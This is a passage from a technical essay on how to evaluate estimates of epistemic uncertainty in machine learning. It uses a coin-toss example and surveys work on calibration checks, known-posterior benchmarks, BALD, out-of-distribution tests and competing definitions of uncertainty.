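| GAPA | Inputs only | Scales that convert distance into variance |

The gradient score is the only one of these methods that works from the frozen network alone. The coin example shows why some further assumption is necessary. The fitted model is the same after 7 heads in 10 tosses as after 700 in 1,000, so any calculation that uses only the fitted model must be wrong in at least one of these cases. Randomly perturbing the weight with a standard deviation of 0.131 gives about the right spread after 10 tosses, but about nine times the right spread after 1,000.

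The same argument applies to a neural network, whose weights at the minimum depend on the average training loss as a function of the weights. A dataset a hundred times larger could have the same average loss function and therefore the same minimum, but the total loss would have a hundred times the curvature there. The Laplace standard deviations would then be about ten times smaller, apart from the effect of the prior. Examining the final weights, gradients or activations could not reveal which dataset the network was trained on.

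A large network often memorizes some of its training examples, so its weights may contain clues about the data. These clues can help, but using them requires an assumption about how training leaves traces in the weights. A user might also know from the documentation that the network trained on a million images, which can help too, but is itself information about the data.

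## How to check an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

We can check a rain forecast against the next day's weather, but no later observation shows how uncertain we should have been about a coin's bias. After 7 heads in 10 tosses, a uniform prior gives a posterior standard deviation of 0.131. Someone who has handled many nearly fair coins might start from a Beta(100, 100) prior, and an equally correct calculation would then give 0.034.

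Avoiding priors does not solve the problem, because we then have to choose which repetitions to imagine. If every repetition uses a coin with a bias of 0.7, the observed frequency of heads in ten tosses has a typical error of 0.145. If each repetition uses a new coin, with biases spread evenly between 0 and 1, the typical error is 0.129.

Even knowing the true bias would not show whether a single interval has the right width. *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) points out that a correct 95% interval still misses the true value 5% of the time, and that Bayesian intervals have the right coverage only on average over the prior, not for each parameter value. Every available check therefore uses many datasets or tests something other than the width.

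### Coverage over simulated datasets

*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) introduced the standard version of this check:

1. Draw a parameter from the prior.
2. Simulate a dataset with that parameter.
3. Run the method on the dataset and draw values from the posterior it reports.
4. Record how the true parameter ranks among those values.

Every rank should be equally common over many rounds. If the true parameter ranks highest or lowest too often, the reported posteriors are too narrow.

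A method can pass this check without using the data. Suppose it reports a uniform distribution for every coin. If the biases are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its 95% interval, from 0.025 to 0.975, contains the true bias 95% of the time. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows how to catch this by ranking the true bias among draws from the reported distribution according to the likelihood each gives the data. After one toss, the true bias has a higher likelihood than a draw from the uniform distribution two thirds of the time, compared with half the time for a draw from the correct posterior.

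Errors can also cancel when coverage is averaged over datasets. If a 95% interval always contains the truth in half of the datasets and contains it 90% of the time in the rest, its average coverage is still 95%. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests the method near the data at hand. The steps are to draw a parameter from the reported posterior, simulate new data from it, refit the model to the real and simulated data together, and rank the parameter among draws from the new posterior. In a model of 50 groups with five observations each, this revealed a failure that the original check missed even with many simulations.

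Exact Bayesian updating passes both versions under any prior, because the check draws its parameters from that same prior. So the uniform and Beta(100, 100) priors would do equally well. Modrák and colleagues also note that simulation cannot show whether the model differs from the process that produced the real data.

### Comparison with a known posterior

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) keeps the inputs of 13 real datasets but generates the outcomes from known priors and known noise. This lets the paper compute the correct posterior and compare 17 methods against it on 312 tasks.

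Their target is the expected excess loss of the method's own prediction, averaged over the correct posterior. For squared error, it has two parts:

epistemic uncertainty = posterior variance + (posterior mean − prediction)²

For the coin that showed 7 heads in 10 tosses, the plug-in prediction of 0.7 gives 0.0171 + 0.0011 = 0.0182. The second term is small here but can be large for a badly fitted model.

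The rank correlation between estimated and true uncertainty ranged across methods from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. Two methods built on Gaussian processes did best, while evidential learning and direct epistemic uncertainty prediction did worst. Every method followed the posterior variance more closely than the full target, so the estimates tended to miss errors in the prediction itself.

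This check is the most direct, but it applies only to the priors that somebody chose. Methods did better when the data came from a prior like their own, although the best and worst methods stayed the same. Rank correlation also ignores scale, so a method whose widths were all ten times too small could still get a perfect score.

### Joint log loss

Joint log loss can be computed from observed outcomes without knowing the correct posterior. On average over the task distribution, the correct posterior predictive distribution has the lowest joint loss of any forecast based on the same data. Suppose ten measurements with unit variance leave a posterior variance of 0.1 for the unknown mean, and a method reports half the correct standard deviation for that mean. Its expected extra joint loss is 0.0013 nats for one further outcome, 0.065 for ten and 0.50 for 100.

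The score combines errors in the posterior's center and width, so a method with a good estimate but too narrow a posterior can score better than one with the right width around a worse estimate. A test can also miss a wrong width if it has few outcomes or its inputs rarely repeat. Dyadic sampling addresses the lack of repetition by repeating two inputs. Osband and colleagues note that pairs are enough for a Gaussian process, because its means and covariances determine the whole distribution, but other models can get every pair right and still be wrong about larger groups.

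### Shrinkage as data accumulate

Epistemic uncertainty should fall on average as data accumulate, though it can rise in a particular case. With a uniform prior on a coin's probability of heads, three heads in three tosses give a posterior standard deviation of 0.163, and a tail on the fourth toss raises it to 0.178. *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Rosso, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) states that epistemic uncertainty should shrink in proportion to 1/n in models whose parameters the data can identify, but that this guarantee does not hold for overparameterized networks.

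Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten image classifiers on subsets of CIFAR-10. The average epistemic uncertainty rose with the number of training images up to about 1,000, then began to fall. In tests with simpler networks, it was low for large networks with little data, where it should have been highest. Under those conditions, the ensembles were worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar images. *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) reports the same pattern and describes a modified ensemble that largely corrects it.

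These failures are informative, but passing the check is only weak evidence that an estimate is right. If a rule always gave a standard deviation of 1/√n, its estimates would shrink at the right rate, but its estimate for the coin with ten tosses would be 0.316, more than twice the posterior value.

The total loss is a poor substitute for this check. *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports image experiments in which the true class probabilities were available. The distance between the forecasts and those probabilities kept falling with more data, even after the total loss had leveled off.

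### Unfamiliar inputs and the choice of data

Many researchers test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it is higher for inputs unlike the training data. Wizgall and colleagues trained their methods on white wines and used epistemic uncertainty to pick out red ones. The methods ranked in nearly the same order as in their comparison with known posteriors. But distance from the training inputs, which does not depend on the outcomes, did just as well, with an AUROC of 0.98.

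They then compared red and white wines at the same distance from the training data. The two methods that did best in the direct comparison dropped from scores of about 0.98 to between 0.53 and 0.55, which is close to guessing. A deep ensemble did best, with 0.67. The new ranking had little or no relation to the ranking in the direct comparison. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) likewise warns that such scores depend on the kind of shift in the test as well as the quality of the uncertainty measure. Evidential models were among the worst at this task in the benchmark *probly* (2026), but that result alone would not show that their widths are wrong.

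Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty could fail a test of whether it detects unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) points out that epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the training data grow, while unfamiliar inputs remain. If we have learned a rule well enough to apply it to new inputs, we should be confident about them, however unusual they are.

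Another common test is whether the estimates help choose which examples to label. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues, 2026) compares these tests with a more direct one. It uses images that many people labeled to estimate the true label probabilities, and from these it estimates each predictor's regret, which is its excess loss over the best possible forecast. It then ranks 14 methods by how well their epistemic estimates identify inputs with high regret. The table shows how this ranking correlates with rankings from other tests.

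| Data | Detecting unfamiliar inputs | Choosing labels | Declining to predict |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H photographs | 0.04 to 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
| DCIC image collections (median) | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL, apparent ages of faces | 0.47 to 0.64 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The values in the last column are high because most inputs with high total loss also had high regret in these datasets. A method could do well on the test of declining to predict by estimating total uncertainty, without separating ignorance from noise.

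Paplhám and colleagues also used the true regret to choose which inputs to label. On the DCIC images, this did about as well as random choice or worse, and standard scores such as the forecast's entropy generally did better. A label is useful if it improves forecasts for many other inputs. The forecast for a strange image may have a large error, yet labeling that image may do little to improve the other forecasts. How well an estimate of ignorance works for choosing labels therefore does not show whether the estimate is right.

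### Definitions that conflict

These tests require an agreed definition of what to measure. *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy*, a 2025 blog post for the machine learning conference ICLR, shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose the all-or-nothing forecaster has narrowed a coin's bias down to 0 or 1, this time with equal probabilities.

A learner might be certain that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails, and consider the two equally likely. If epistemic uncertainty is disagreement among plausible models, this learner's is as high as possible. The mutual information between the next toss and the coin's bias is ln 2, or 0.693 nats, compared with 0.193 for a uniform distribution over all biases. But if epistemic uncertainty depends on how many models remain plausible, the learner's is close to the minimum, because only two biases remain, and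 the uniform distribution is the most uncertain.

Both answers reflect something true about the learner, who is maximally unsure about the next toss but would be certain after seeing it. The disagreement measure is more useful for deciding whether that toss is worth making, because it measures how much the learner would learn from it.

Other researchers equate epistemic uncertainty with a low density of training data near the input. This definition gives no fixed answer in the example, because the answer depends on how many earlier observations were close to the new input compared with other inputs, and on how quickly we assume uncertainty grows with distance. The outcomes do not matter, so ten identical tosses and ten mixed ones would give the same estimate.

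### What BALD estimates

In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that two categories are too few for all the quantities researchers want to measure. People use "aleatoric" for the randomness of the training data, the randomness of the test data, the entropy a model's forecast would have after unlimited data, and the model's current estimate of that entropy. These can differ, for example if the model is wrong or the test data come from a different source than the training data. "Epistemic" can refer to the entropy of the parameters, the mutual information, or the reduction in the forecast's entropy that unlimited data would bring.

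The mutual information between the next outcome and the parameters is also known as BALD, short for Bayesian active learning by disagreement. For the coin with the Beta(8, 4) posterior, it is 0.040 nats. Researchers often treat it as the amount by which more data would eventually reduce predictive uncertainty. The coin example shows how far off this can be:

| True bias | BALD | Average fall in the posterior's entropy after one toss | Eventual fall in the forecast's entropy |
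|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.040 | 0.029 | −0.057 |
| 0.7 | 0.040 | 0.042 | 0.026 |
| 0.9 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 0.311 |

If the coin is fair, unlimited tosses would make the forecast more uncertain, raising its entropy from 0.637 to 0.693. If the bias is 0.9, the entropy would fall by almost eight times the BALD score. BALD averages these eventual changes over the posterior, so it is right on average if the prior is right, but it can be far off for a particular coin.

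BALD is much closer to the third column, the information about the bias that one more toss would provide. Bickford Smith and colleagues found the same in simulations with 1 to 1,000 observations, and suggest this may explain why BALD works well for choosing data. Someone labeling examples usually retrains after a few labels, so the short-term gain matters most. BALD also avoids inputs whose outcomes are uncertain only because of noise. A coin known to be fair has a higher predictive entropy than the Beta(8, 4) coin, 0.693 against 0.637, but its BALD score is zero because we would learn nothing about its bias from another toss. In Bickford Smith and colleagues' experiments, BALD chose better training data than entropy did, although entropy was closer to the long-run reduction. They add that BALD can waste labels on parameters that hardly affect the predictions of interest.

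### Starting from a decision

Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision that someone has to make and the loss attached to it. If h is the expected loss of the best available action, the part of it that m new observations would remove is

expected reduction = h(now) − E[h(after m more observations)]

To compute epistemic uncertainty, we must specify the loss, how we would collect the observations, and how the learning method would actually update on them. The method need not be Bayesian or have a distribution over parameters.

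In the earlier bet, which costs 0.60 and pays 1 for heads, seeing a free toss first was worth nothing under the Beta(8, 4) posterior. Learning the exact bias would be worth 0.028 on average, because we could decline the bet whenever the bias was below 0.60. The BALD score doesn't determine either value, because it is based on log loss rather than this bet's payoff.

This approach avoids much of the argument over definitions, because different decisions can call for different measures. But it does not provide a ground truth, because we do not know the future data and in practice have to simulate them from the model, as in predictive resampling. If the simulations are poor, the estimated value of more data will be wrong. Bickford Smith and colleagues therefore recommend testing predictions against outside data, and warn that a model's own uncertainty estimate is not, by itself, a reliable sign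 of whether to trust the model.

### Errors that the spread leaves out

In *Position*, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2026) argue that current estimates of epistemic uncertainty are incomplete even if they measure the spread of a model's forecasts well. They want the term to cover every reason a forecast may differ from the truth, including a model that is too simple, bias from the training method, a limited dataset, randomness in training, and a change between training and test data.

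Bias is especially easy to mistake for noise. Suppose a network estimates both the mean and the variance of an outcome, and its mean is consistently wrong by 0.5. If the true noise variance is 1, the network will learn a variance of 1 + 0.5² = 1.25, all of which will count as aleatoric uncertainty. In one experiment, the true function oscillated quickly in a region with almost no noise. A deep ensemble smoothed over the oscillations, and because its members all made the same error, its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty there was high and its estimate of epistemic uncertainty was low.

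Jiménez and colleagues measured what the ensemble missed by generating 20 datasets from the same process and training ten networks on each. The ensemble's estimate left out the variation between datasets, as expected for networks that share one dataset. The other methods they tested also gave estimates below the full variation. The researchers recommend treating such estimates as lower bounds.

This reference helps find missing variation, but Wizgall and colleagues object that it averages over datasets that might have occurred, whereas a posterior conditions on the one that did. For a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, the standard deviation of the fraction of heads over repeated sets of ten tosses is 0.145, whether our own ten tosses gave seven heads or ten.

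### Correlation between the two parts

If a method separates ignorance from noise, we might expect its epistemic and aleatoric estimates to vary independently. The ICLR blog post cites a 2024 study by Mucsányi and colleagues, who found rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999 between the two estimates for all twelve methods they tested. The two estimates were also about equally good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, a test of epistemic uncertainty, and at predicting disagreement among human labelers, a test of aleatoric uncertainty. This suggests that they mostly carried the same information.

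However, a correlation between epistemic and aleatoric estimates does not by itself prove that the estimates are wrong. Under a uniform prior, the epistemic share of a coin's variance depends only on the number of tosses. If we toss many different coins ten times each, the exact epistemic and aleatoric variances therefore have a correlation of 1. The correlation can be lower only if some coins are tossed more often than others.

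The true epistemic and aleatoric components also correlate in real data. Paplhám and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.87 on CIFAR-10H. In the simulated tasks of Wizgall and colleagues, the correct posterior variance and the noise had an average correlation of 0.42. The estimates from most methods had correlations within about 0.15 of that, though those from one method based on boosted trees had a correlation of 1.00. The excess over the correct correlation was larger when the definition of epistemic uncertainty included errors in the prediction.

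de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, require each estimate to follow its own kind of uncertainty and to be unaffected by the other. An ensemble trained on ImageNet met both conditions for epistemic uncertainty, but its aleatoric estimates failed the second. *Structural Separation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty across Supervised Latent Variable Models* (2026) reduces the correlation by training separate parts of a network, one on prediction errors and the other on ambiguous labels. This can produce more useful estimates, but a lower correlation does not by itself make them more accurate. Even the exact posterior for the coin would fail a strict test of independence, because its width depends on how random the coin is.

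### Which criticisms affect the claim about maximum likelihood

The criticisms of BALD, of tests with unfamiliar inputs and of correlated estimates apply to particular scores, not to the claim that a near-optimal predictor may provide no estimate of its epistemic uncertainty. That claim holds under all three definitions, because we cannot work out from the fitted coin alone how much plausible models disagree, how many remain plausible, or how much data we had.

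The claim that good predictors may not know how much they do not know needs rewording if epistemic uncertainty means the predictor's actual excess loss compared with the truth. A near-optimal predictor then has little epistemic uncertainty on average, as long as the lowest achievable excess loss is itself small. If the coin's bias happens to equal the plug-in estimate of 0.7, the plug-in prediction has no epistemic uncertainty. Wizgall and colleagues reject this definition because a learner cannot detect that its guess was lucky. Even under this definition, maximum likelihood does not give the size of the excess loss.

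Bias and the lack of a ground truth matter more for the proposed remedies. Wang and Holmes aim to recover the posterior whose prior is the task distribution, so the correct width of that posterior depends on the task distribution. If the model cannot represent the real process, even a perfectly recovered posterior can leave out the largest source of error.
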